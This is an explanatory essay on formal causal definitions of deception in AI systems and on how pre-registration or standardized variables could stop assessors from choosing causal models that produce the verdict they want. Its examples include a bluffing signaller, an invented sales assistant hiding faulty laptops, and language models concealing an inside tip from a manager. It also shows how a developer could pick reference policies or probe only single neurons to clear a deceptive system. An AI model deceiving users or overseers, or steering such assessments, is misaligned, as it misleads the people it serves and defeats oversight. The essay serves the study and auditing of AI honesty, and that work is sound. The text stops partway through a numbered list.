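# Pre-registered and standardized causal variables for formal assessments of deception in AI systems

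## What does a formal deception assessment test?

A formal deception assessment tests whether an AI system meets a mathematical definition of deceiving someone. Developers, outside auditors and regulators have reason to want such a test, because people may say a model "lied" when its false statement came from ignorance, a confusing prompt or chance. The formal definitions are causal, meaning they depend on what the system would have done if parts of its situation had been different. The assessor must therefore first write down a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. The final verdict is "deceptive", "not deceptive" or "not assessable".

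A company that wants its product cleared, or a rival that wants it condemned, could choose a causal model that gives the verdict it wants, perhaps without noticing. Medicine and the social sciences have a similar problem with data analysis. One of their remedies is pre-registration, in which researchers commit to a time-stamped study plan before anyone sees the results. A stricter remedy would be a standardized set of variables, written by a common body, that every assessment of a given kind must use. How much either remedy could help deception assessments depends on how much the definitions leave open, which takes some mathematics to see.

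*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show why output alone cannot establish deception. A machine flips two coins. One determines whether it trades on insider information, and the other determines whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and does not admit it, so the transcript looks like deliberate concealment. But the coin flips are independent, and nothing in the machine selects the concealment for its effect on the user. A definition of deception should distinguish this machine from one that hides the trade because the user would otherwise object.

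### Causal models and influence diagrams

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build a small causal model of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, which sends it down a side track where it kills one. The variable A equals 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 if not. O₁ equals 1 if the five die, and O₂ equals 1 if the one dies. The equations O₁ = 1 − A and O₂ = A connect these variables. A is determined by "exogenous" variables, which lie outside the model. A setting is one full assignment of values to the exogenous variables. Once the setting is known, the equations give every other value.

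An intervention sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation with a fixed value. To find what would happen if the man on the side track were certain to survive, one replaces O₂ = A with O₂ = 0 and solves again. This intervention does not change the lever's position or reveal it, whereas observing that the man is alive implies that nobody pulled the lever.

So far the model does not include an agent with goals. Influence diagrams, an older tool for analysing decisions, include one by dividing variables into chance variables, which are determined by the environment, decision variables, which the agent chooses, and utility variables, which measure how well the agent does. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) combined the two frameworks in the structural causal influence model. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates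 it with a recommender algorithm. A chance variable X is the user's taste, which is comedy or drama with equal probability. The decision D is whether to show comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches if the content matches the taste or is addictive, and the algorithm's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. Here, a helpful policy that matches the user's taste and a manipulative policy that always shows addictive content both get the full utility, so we can't distinguish them by their scores. We can distinguish them by intervening on the user's equation. If we replace it with one for a person whom addictive content does not tempt, the manipulative policy gets no utility, while the helpful one gets as much as before. Adding a second agent with its own decisions and utilities makes the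 model a structural causal game. Modeling deception requires such a game because there must be another agent to deceive.

### Three conditions

The definition that most of this literature builds on comes from Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it as follows. A system S deceives a recipient T about a proposition φ if

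1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

A system can meet the conditions without lying, for example through a true but misleading statement, an omission or a gesture. Honest error does not count as deception, because a system that itself acts on φ fails the last condition. Accidental misleading does not count either, because it is unintentional.

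*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the definition to a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and its opponent sees this before choosing whether to attack. The signaller earns 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only if it retreats, so a weak signaller avoids attack by bluffing that it is strong.

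Under the definition, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently had it observed that φ is false. The opponent does not attack the weak signaller, just as it would not attack one it had seen to be strong, but it would attack one it had seen to be weak. It therefore falsely believes that the weak signaller is strong. The second condition is needed because an opponent that never attacked anyone would also act as though every signaller were strong, and nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it believed a signaller was strong or weak.

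The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not respond to the proposition that it is strong, and the same test, oddly, finds no belief in that proposition. This satisfies the last condition, which requires only the absence of belief. The definition does not require the system to know that φ is false, so a system wholly indifferent to the truth of φ could also qualify, provided it meets the intention condition.

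The belief test is harder to run on language models. To show that a model does not believe what it told a user, an assessor will usually look for another conversation in which the model acts on the opposite belief. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, found that a prompt can sometimes appear to change a model's beliefs, so a statement that contradicts what the model says elsewhere may be better understood as honest in its own context. The assessor then has to judge which conversation shows the model's "real" belief.

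### Intention

Ward and colleagues start from the rough idea that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money had been coming anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect that he foresaw but did not intend, since he would still have lit the fire if the car was going to be destroyed anyway.

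The idea needs two changes. First, people often act for several reasons at once. For example, Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would be enough alone. The assessor must therefore be able to guarantee several outcomes together. Second, outcomes can happen by luck. If the recommender's user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, the algorithm gains utility, but it did not cause that viewing and so did not intend it. The assessor must therefore be able to guarantee an outcome in some settings and leave it unchanged in others.

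With the repairs in place the definition reads as follows. Let π be the policy that the agent follows and π′ a reference policy, something it could have done instead. Let Y be a set of variables and W the settings in which the assessor holds them fixed. The agent intentionally causes the values of Y in W if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y held in W at the values it takes under π)

where EU is expected utility, and if no smaller Y or W satisfies the inequality. The left side is what the agent gets by doing what it does. The right side is what the alternative would bring if the outcomes in question came free of charge. Where the alternative then does at least as well, obtaining those outcomes was the agent's reason for preferring π. The demand for the smallest Y and W, called the minimality condition, keeps side effects out. Without it, the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives, could ride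 along in Y and count as something she intended.

In the war game, always defending earns the signaller 3 when strong and 2 when weak, or 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average. The honest reference policy is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. It earns 3 when strong but only 1 when weak, because the opponent attacks, so it averages 2.8. If the opponent's decision is fixed at "no attack", the honest policy earns 3 in every setting. This exceeds 2.9, so the inequality holds, which means the signaller bluffs in order to keep the opponent from attacking. Fixing the opponent's decision in the weak setting is enough, since a strong signaller defends and earns 3 under either policy. Minimality therefore limits the finding to the weak setting, where the signaller is bluffing. There the opponent also has a false belief that the signaller does not share, so all the conditions for deception hold.

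The minimality condition and the reference set both come from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who show that the choice of reference set can change what an agent counts as intending. In their example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both outcomes if the alternative is not working, but if the alternative is a job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents instead, he intends only to impress her, because he would earn the money either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intentions depend on the model, including its choice of variables (which can be enough to reverse a verdict), and that people may disagree about which model is right.

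### The path condition

Part of the test requires no numbers. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the diagram must contain a directed path from the agent's decision through that outcome to the agent's utility. Bob's fire leads to the insurance payment, which leads to his utility. The fire also affects Alice's car, but no arrow runs from the car to anything Bob cares about. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved the same criterion for "instrumental control incentives", which exist where an optimal agent would use its decision to control a variable as a means of gaining utility.

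The result is weaker in the other direction. For any diagram with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the outcome intentional, but others may not. The absence of a path rules out intention, which matters for an audit. If the assessor draws a diagram in which the user's decision does not affect the system's utility, the system is cleared of deception before anyone runs a test.

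Sahbane and colleagues also tried to use the path condition to prevent deception. During training they removed the link from the signaller's decision to the opponent's, and in the war game the signaller learned the honest policy. In a second game, where the signaller could gain only by helping or misleading the other player about a hidden number, it learned nothing. Teaching and honest advice also involve a path to the recipient's decision, so finding one is not evidence of deceit on its own.

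### Testing a system whose goals nobody knows

The inequality depends on the agent's utility and its own picture of the world, and an assessor has neither for a deployed language model. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version, in which the assessor holds the outcome fixed and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and the set of fixed outcomes is minimal, the outcome was intended. They prove that this version agrees with the original definition for an agent that maximises expected utility under every intervention and departs from a policy only for a strict gain. Real systems meet those assumptions approximately at best.

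Ward and colleagues illustrate the test with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the far end of a level. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end. When the coin was placed directly in front of this agent, the agent still ran to the end. Getting the coin did not change its policy, so getting the coin was not, at least by itself, its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course. Applying the test strictly would require checking every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues concede is infeasible in practice.

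They then give GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, a message from a user who thinks he is having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. The experimenters repeat the message with one added sentence saying that an ambulance is already on the way. This time GPT-4 recommends a regular-strength aspirin if he has no allergy. Ward and colleagues take this change in advice, once medical help was guaranteed, as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical attention.

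In another demonstration, the system prompt gives GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". GPT-4 hints at yellow fruit, stops if the user mentions a banana unprompted, and keeps hinting if the user mentions an apple. Under the behavioural test, it therefore intends the user to say "banana" but not "apple". The result does not depend on the goal having come from the prompt, but that would matter to others. Smith and colleagues think it unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is engaged in strategic deception, and Shkolnikov does not count a goal supplied by the prompt as evidence that the model originated the strategy. A verdict of "deceptive" under this definition is a claim about the behaviour's purpose, not about the model's own independent aims.

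The most instructive case is one where the test seems to give the wrong result. A user asks GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it complies. When the user adds that he already knows how to make C-4, it refuses. Read naively, this result implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with C-4 until the added sentence named it, in which case it understood the situation differently from the assessor. Or it may have already made the connection, and the sentence changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. Under either explanation, the sentence did more than fix one variable. An intervention in a causal diagram replaces one equation and leaves the rest alone, but adding a sentence to a chat may change several things at once.

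Ward and colleagues state that all these demonstrations assume the observer and the agent share one causal model of the environment, and that the observer can make enough interventions to infer intent. To show what can happen when the models differ, they give the example of Louis, who is driving to murder his uncle when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian who happens to be his uncle. Louis seems to have carried out his plan if the model treats the uncle and the pedestrian as one person, but in his own model they are two people, and he did not intend to kill the pedestrian. Ward and colleagues leave open whether a language model works from a causal model in this sense at all.

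The assessor also has to define what counts as a change in policy. In the demonstrations, any "semantically different" output counted. This standard is loose because wording alone can shift a model's replies, and the published examples are single exchanges. Language models also usually pick each word partly at random. Shkolnikov points out that a model can strongly favour the truthful answer and still occasionally produce the false one, so a serious test would need repeated runs or the probabilities the model gives to each answer.

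### Definitions that look only at effects

Given these difficulties, some researchers drop intention from the definition of deception. *AI Deception*, a large survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), borrows a definition from the study of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the signaller's own, acts reasonably on it, and the action brings the signaller an actual or potential benefit. Under such a definition, a stick insect deceives the bird that overlooks it. Smith and colleagues call this passive deception, because the insect cannot stop. They contrast it with a dog that has learned to whine at the door to be let out to play, and with a poker player who bluffs to change what an opponent thinks. Distinguishing the dog's behaviour from the poker player's requires counterfactual evidence, such as whether the dog gives up when its owner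 is plainly sceptical.

For some purposes, the difference doesn't matter. Flattery that feeds a user's delusions does harm whether or not anything was intended, and Smith and colleagues expect that developers can measure and reduce it by ordinary means. Shkolnikov finds an earlier definition by Peter Park and colleagues, which also doesn't require a mental state, useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a system behaved as it did. This seems right, since a regulator counting injured consumers can work with effects, while an auditor asking whether a model will mislead its overseers when it would benefit from doing so needs something like intention.

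Dropping intention from the definition simplifies the assessor's task less than one might hope, because the condition about the receiver's belief still refers to what the signaller believes. To separate deception from hallucination, Chen and colleagues also look for signals that become more likely as they become more useful to the system, that recur in similar contexts, and that change the receiver's beliefs and actions in controlled interventions. These criteria again require someone to choose variables, a measure of benefit and a set of interventions.

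### What the assessor must choose

Sahbane and colleagues turned the three-part definition into a program. It takes a game, the players' policies, a reference policy, the names of the two parties and a proposition, checks every possible setting, and returns "true" if all the conditions hold in any of them. On their two toy games it is exact. But the person who runs the program supplies every one of those inputs, and for a real AI system each is open to argument. The choices are these:

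- The variable set: which quantities enter the model, and which arrows connect them. Leave out the arrow from the user's decision to the system's utility and the path condition can never hold.
- The values that each variable may take. If the recommender's decision could only be "comedy" or "drama", the addictive policy would vanish from the analysis.
- The target proposition, meaning the statement about which the recipient is supposedly deceived. A customer may be wrong to believe that a product is safe and right to believe that it passed its last inspection.
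- The reference policies. Candid disclosure, silence, refusal and doing nothing are all possible comparisons, and each can give a different account of what the system was after.
- The admissible interventions, which are those that count as evidence. An added sentence in the prompt is one kind. A direct change to the network's internal activations is another, and the two need not agree.
- The abstraction level, or how coarsely to describe the system: single neurons, the model's text, or the whole product with its hidden instructions and filters. An assessor who works with the internals also needs an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the variables of the causal model.
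- The threshold: how different the behaviour must be, and over how many runs, before it counts as a change. There is a second threshold in how often deception must occur. Sahbane and colleagues' program needs only one deceptive setting, while an assessor of a product with millions of users might reasonably want a rate.

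## Can a different choice of variables reverse the verdict?

Changing a single item on that list can switch the verdict from "deceptive" to "not deceptive", even when the system, its users and its words stay the same. The invented example below shows how this can happen.

### One sales assistant, four models

A shop's AI sales assistant answers questions about a laptop. One unit in five is faulty, and the assistant can see from the stock record which ones. It tells every customer that the laptop is sound, and it earns 1 for each sale. A customer gains 1 from a sound laptop and loses 2 on a faulty one, so buying blind is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. Customers therefore buy if the assistant says "sound" (which it says to everyone) or says nothing, and they refuse if it says "faulty". The assistant could have followed other policies, with these results per customer:

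| Policy | Assistant earns | Customer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "sound" | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Say nothing | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Report truthfully | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always say "faulty" | 0 | 0 |

In Model 1, the assessor takes truthful reporting as the reference policy, which earns 0.8 against the assistant's 1.0. If the assessor guarantees the sale whenever the laptop is faulty, truthful reporting also earns 1.0 and the intention inequality holds. Guaranteeing the sale in only some of the faulty cases would not be enough, so the minimality condition is also met, and the assistant intends to sell the faulty laptops. The buyer of a faulty laptop acts as though it were sound but would have refused it after seeing the fault, so the buyer falsely believes it is sound. The assistant says the same thing about every unit, so under the behavioural test it does not believe that a faulty unit is sound. All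 three conditions hold, so the verdict is "deceptive".

Model 2 differs only in using silence as the reference policy. Silence also earns 1.0, so the inequality holds before the assessor guarantees anything. The smallest set of outcomes that satisfies it is the empty set, so the assistant intended nothing and therefore did not deceive. This reasoning has some basis, since the customers would have bought anyway and a silent assistant would have left them no better off.

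But a small change in customers' behavior can undo this result. If one customer in twenty walks out when the assistant says nothing, whatever the state of the laptop, silence earns only 0.95, and the assessor must guarantee those customers' purchases to bring it back to 1.0. The assistant now intends those sales, a fifth of which are of faulty laptops, so it again deceives in 1% of conversations. Sahbane and colleagues' program would return "true", because it needs only one deceptive setting.

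With both alternatives on the list, the verdict depends on how the assessor checks minimality. Ward and colleagues require that some policy in the reference set satisfy the inequality, and that no smaller set of outcomes do so, which is the minimality condition. If the assessor checks minimality separately for each alternative, as their proofs seem to assume, the finding of Model 1 stands even after silence is added. If the assessor checks it across the whole reference set at once, the finding no longer holds once silence is added.

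Model 3 uses truthful reporting as the reference policy again, so the assistant again intends the sale. This time the assessor changes the target proposition from "this laptop is sound" to "this laptop passed the factory test". Every unit passed, including those that later developed faults, so the customer's belief is true in every case and the verdict is "not deceptive". The definition does not require the assessor to base the target proposition on the system's words.

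Model 4 changes the abstraction level by representing the product's two components separately. A writer drafts the message, and a scorer, which the engineers fitted to past sales and then froze, predicts how likely the message is to produce a sale. The writer's utility is this score, which is 1 for "sound" and 0 for "faulty", so the writer still gets 1.0 by always saying "sound" and 0.8 by telling the truth. This time, guaranteeing the sale leaves the truthful policy at 0.8, because the score depends only on the message. No path runs from the message through the purchase to the writer's utility, so the path condition rules out an intention to cause the sale. The writer intends a high predicted chance of a sale, and the sale itself counts as a side effect. The frozen scorer intends nothing because it makes no decisions.

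Under all four models, the customers hear the same sentence and end up 0.4 worse off on average than they would with a truthful assistant.

### Decisions and utilities depend on what else is in the model

Researchers have run into versions of Model 4 without meaning to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) aims to derive diagrams from experiments instead of having modellers assume them. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a mouse that usually finds cheese on the right learns to go right, and if the experimenters move the cheese, it learns to go left. To record such adaptation, the paper gives every variable in the diagram a mechanism, a second variable that represents the rule determining the first. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and observes which others respond. A variable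 is a decision if its mechanism adapts for the sake of something downstream. It is a utility if a decision adapts to it for that variable's own sake.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the correct diagram under certain assumptions, chiefly that agents respond optimally to every change. But the procedure starts from a list of variables that somebody has already chosen, and the labels depend on that list. In their example, the variables are a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. With all three included, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility, as though the designer wanted that kind of thermometer for its own sake. Kenton and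 colleagues regard each of these labels as reasonable within its model. Similarly, the predicted sale in Model 4 looks like a final goal because the model doesn't include what the engineers wanted the predictions for.

Whether a system counts as an agent at all can depend on where the modeller draws its boundary. A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process adapts to changes in the world, but the finished policy generally does not. An assessor who models only the finished system could therefore report that it contains nothing capable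 of intent. Ward and colleagues argue the opposite about GPT-4, on the grounds that it adapts to changes described in its prompt without retraining.

The closest published parallel to Model 4 concerns recommender systems, which may nudge users toward extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks, computed from a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. Their diagram has no path from the opinion the user forms after seeing the recommendations to the recommender's utility, so they considered the design safe.

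Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, reply that this depends on where the model of the user came from. If the engineers fitted it to past clicks, as is common, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and through it the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though the diagram looks the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of path analysis is trustworthy only if the decision rules are the only mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms. Model 4 fails that requirement because the scorer's predictions depend on how past customers behaved.

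Kenton and colleagues' actor-critic example shows that even a careful modeller can run into this problem. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor uses those predictions to choose one. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is higher the closer that prediction is to the actual reward. In 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised an apparently reasonable diagram of this system in which the actor is not an agent. The diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward. Kenton and colleagues say this is wrong because, in practice, the system is trying to influence both.

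Kenton and colleagues' own procedure produces a diagram with two agents, to which the existing single-agent analysis does not apply. A coarser diagram, with fewer variables and a single agent, shows the expected incentives. They consider both diagrams accurate. An assessor who wanted to clear a product built this way could therefore choose the detailed diagram and report that the standard test finds nothing, without saying anything false about how the product works.

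### Is one of the models right?

The problem predates this work on AI agents. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) argues that the choice of variables in a causal model is partly subjective, but that once the modeller has chosen them, the world determines which equations are correct, and in principle anyone can check those equations by intervening.

Their main example has Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the model's only variables are whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws and whether the bottle shatters, the two throws play identical roles and both count as causes. If the modeller adds variables for whose rock hits the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts. The smaller model's equations were correct, but they could not distinguish two rocks arriving together from one arriving first. The choice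 of variables can also change a verdict about intention, because Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision actually caused that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

The distinction between equations and variables helps separate Model 4 from the other three laptop models. Model 4 suggests that the assistant's messages have nothing to do with getting customers to buy, and an experiment can test this. The assessor could change how customers respond, have the engineers refit the scorer, and see whether the writer's messages change. If they do, Model 4 has left out something that matters. No experiment of this kind can decide between the other three models. A silent assistant would have earned as much, and the laptops did pass the factory test, so assessors who disagree about these models disagree about which question to ask.

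Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers it a feature of the approach that two closely related models can disagree about whether A caused B, because this moves the dispute to the right question of whose model better represents what people want to reason about. Lawyers often argue this way. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock, a lawyer who blames faulty brakes for an accident must be able to justify the model behind the claim, and the opposing lawyer must know what counts as a legitimate attack on it.

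This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it relies on having an opponent. A company that assesses its own product, or hires the assessor, may not have one. A critic of a closed product may also have no opponent if the developer will not release the information that would refute the criticism.

Ward and colleagues require the assessor's causal model to match the system's own, which would remove much of the assessor's freedom to choose variables and arrows. If the sales assistant internally represents customers and their purchases, a model that leaves out the effect of purchases on the assistant's goals is wrong. However, Ward and colleagues concede that the causal model inside a real AI system is difficult to examine. Even an assessor who could read it perfectly would still have some choices to make. For example, the assistant's model might include both the laptop's condition and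 its factory test, and the assessor would have to decide which of the two the customer was entitled to be right about.

### Sampled words and underlying scores

At each step, a language model computes a score for every possible next word or word fragment, and a separate sampling rule then picks one. The assessor can treat either the chosen word or fragment or the ranking of the scores as the system's decision.

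Shkolnikov defines "selection misattribution" as the error of treating a false answer as the model's preference when the sampling rule picked it over a truthful answer that the model ranked higher. This is one of four errors he describes and tests on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, whose scores outsiders can inspect. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, so the numbers below are best treated as illustrations until others repeat them.

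For selection misattribution, Shkolnikov showed the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about how often something happened in it. Many sampling rules discard unlikely answers. Under his rule, the false answer could be sampled in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one sampled answer in five was false. In all the other cases, the rule had discarded the false answer, so none could be sampled. A developer can therefore change how many falsehoods an assessor sees by adjusting the sampling rule, without changing the model. When a random selector outside the model chose between the two answers, about 53% of the reports were false, even though the models preferred the truth in most cases.

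He uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice existed earlier. He told the models to choose secretly among ten options and to reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. Yet the later answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt stated a secret choice, the model later assigned that choice a probability of about 99.9%. In the laptop case, the assistant's later answer about whether it had known of the fault would therefore be weak evidence of what it represented during the sale.

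The error closest to the intention condition is "utility misattribution", which is treating a preference for a false answer as deceit without showing that the benefit of misleading someone contributes to that preference. In this test, the models played a trading system that had acted on an inside tip, and their manager asked whether they had received non-public information. The preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, when the manager did not already know about the tip. This is evidence that the recipient's knowledge affects the answer, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording. The difference was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively framed questions, and 8 points and 1 point for negatively framed ones. Shkolnikov also varied whether concealment was rewarded, but the models failed the checks of whether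 they had registered the payoff rule. The experiment therefore could not show how the preference depends on the payoff, which the intention inequality requires.

"Emergence misattribution" is the error of concluding from deceptive behaviour that the model came up with the strategy itself. Shkolnikov gave the models a goal and circumstances that made concealment useful, then compared this with a prompt that also spelled out the tactic. Spelling it out raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so the goal and circumstances alone did not have the same effect. He pre-registered his other experiments but not this one, and says readers should not treat it as confirmatory.

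The better choice between words and scores depends on what the assessment is for. An assessor of the product has reason to use the words, because customers receive them, while an assessor who wants to know whether the model itself favours misleading answers has reason to use the scores. A sales assistant that scores the truth highest but sometimes samples a falsehood could fail the assessment of its words and pass the assessment of its scores, even if both assessors report their measurements correctly.

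### Who gains from each choice

A general rule follows from the intention inequality. If a reference policy earns at least as much as what the system actually did, the assessor has nothing to guarantee, and that comparison can never show intent. A developer seeking clearance therefore wants lucrative alternatives in the comparison, and a critic seeking a finding wants poor ones. The other choices divide the two sides in similar ways:

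| Choice | Helps a developer seeking clearance | Helps a critic seeking a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | One that earns as much, such as silence | One that earns less, such as turning every customer away |
| Target proposition | Something narrow and true, such as "passed the factory test" | Something broad that many customers get wrong |
| Abstraction level | Separate components, each with its own score | The whole product, with sales as its utility |
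| Output | The answer that the model ranks highest | Sampled words over many conversations |
| Wording of the test questions | The version with the smallest effect | The version with the largest effect |

A critic has enough choice to make an honest system count as deceptive. Suppose a sales assistant reports every fault truthfully and earns 0.8. A rival's assessor compares it with a policy of calling every laptop faulty, which earns nothing. If the sales of the sound laptops were guaranteed, that policy would also earn 0.8, so the truthful assistant counts as intending those sales. The assessor then picks "the battery will last five years" as the target proposition. This is false of some of the sound laptops, but customers buy them as though it were true and would refuse if they knew otherwise. The assistant's reports do not vary with battery life, so it has no belief about the proposition.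 All three conditions hold, so the assistant counts as deceptive although it has never said anything false.

An auditor whom the developer pays and might hire again has a reason to prefer choices that clear the system, while one who works for a competitor or has built a reputation on exposing dangerous systems has a reason to prefer choices that lead to a finding of deception. The developer usually has better information, such as what its sales would be under different policies, and it also decides where one component ends and the next begins and sets the sampling rule. The critic benefits if a single deceptive setting is enough for a finding, as it may be.

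Motivated model choice need not involve bad faith. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding recommenders for predicted clicks to protect users, yet their diagram made the design look safer than it may be. Most of the choices in the table are also defensible individually. A sales assistant really could stay silent, and buyers do care about factory tests. Someone who reads only the finished assessment therefore cannot tell whether the assessor made these choices before or after learning which verdict they would give.

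## Why must the reading of a network's internals be fixed as well?

Looking inside the system could help settle some of these disputes. Suppose the shop's repair staff also use the sales assistant, and it tells them truthfully which laptops are faulty. If an assessor found an internal state that tracks the fault even while the assistant tells a customer that the laptop is sound, that would be good evidence of concealment. A plan might therefore name "belief" and "intent" as variables in advance and require the assessor to find them in the network. But a network contains only numbers, and somebody has to decide which of them count as a belief. This decision can reverse a finding, just as the choice of variables can.

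### When a simple model describes a network

Engineers can read every weight in a neural network and every activation (the number that a neuron produces for a given input). *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that they still lack an account that people can understand and that is not a "just-so" story unrelated to what happens inside the network. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model, called the high-level model, is a faithful simplification of the network.

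The test compares two ways of working out the effect of a change inside the network. In the first, the assessor makes the change, runs the network, and uses the alignment map to translate the result into the high-level variables. In the second, the assessor uses the map to translate the change itself, makes the translated change in the high-level model, and works out the result there. The high-level model is faithful if both methods give the same result for every input and every permitted change.

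The usual change is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, copies part of the internal state from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run finish. If the copied part carries the belief, the output should match the high-level model's output when only the belief is swapped.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The numbers below are theirs and the laptop story is invented. The network receives p, which is 1 if the laptop is faulty, and q, which is 1 if the person asking is on the repair staff. It should report a fault only if both are 1. The high-level model has one variable for whether the assistant believes the laptop is faulty and another for whether it is willing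 to say so. Two neurons compute

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and the network reports a fault if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when p and q are both 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network always answers correctly.

Suppose the assessor guesses that h₁ is the belief. The base input is a repairer asking about a sound laptop (h₁ = −0.34, h₂ = 0.94), and the source is a repairer asking about a faulty one (h₁ = 0.60, h₂ = 1.28). Copying h₁ from the source into the base gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still reports no fault. In the high-level model, swapping the belief would have produced a report of a fault. The assessor concludes that the network has no separate belief about the fault.

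But each neuron holds a mixture of p and q. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees recovers p and q exactly. If the assessor swaps the first rotated coordinate instead of the first neuron, every interchange comes out as the high-level model predicts. Geiger and colleagues call the earlier negative finding spurious, because nothing had justified using single neurons as the coordinates. A developer who wanted to report that its assistant holds no belief about faults could test only individual neurons, and every measurement in its report would still be accurate.

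In a real network nobody knows the right rotation. Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger and colleagues, is a method for finding one. The experimenter picks a layer and the number of coordinates that will stand for each variable, then draws many pairs of inputs. For each pair, the high-level model gives the output that should follow from the swap. The program makes the swap using its current rotation, compares the network's output with that target, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error, leaving the network's weights unchanged. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on fresh pairs that give the predicted output. Because the program adjusts the rotation to fit the high-level model's predictions, a high score means little unless we know how well a wrong model would have scored.

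Part of a network can match a proposed causal variable perfectly and still encode something else. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. The trained model matched, with 100% accuracy, a high-level model containing a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer inspection showed that the part of the network matched to this variable held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. Similarly, what looks like a belief that a laptop is faulty could be a copy of the wording in the stock record.

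### Any network can match any algorithm

A rotation is a linear map, which means that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the assessor may use any reversible map at all. They proved that some map will then match any network perfectly to any algorithm, given five assumptions:

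1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. Text and digital images both qualify.
2. No two inputs leave the network in the same internal state at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that would produce it.
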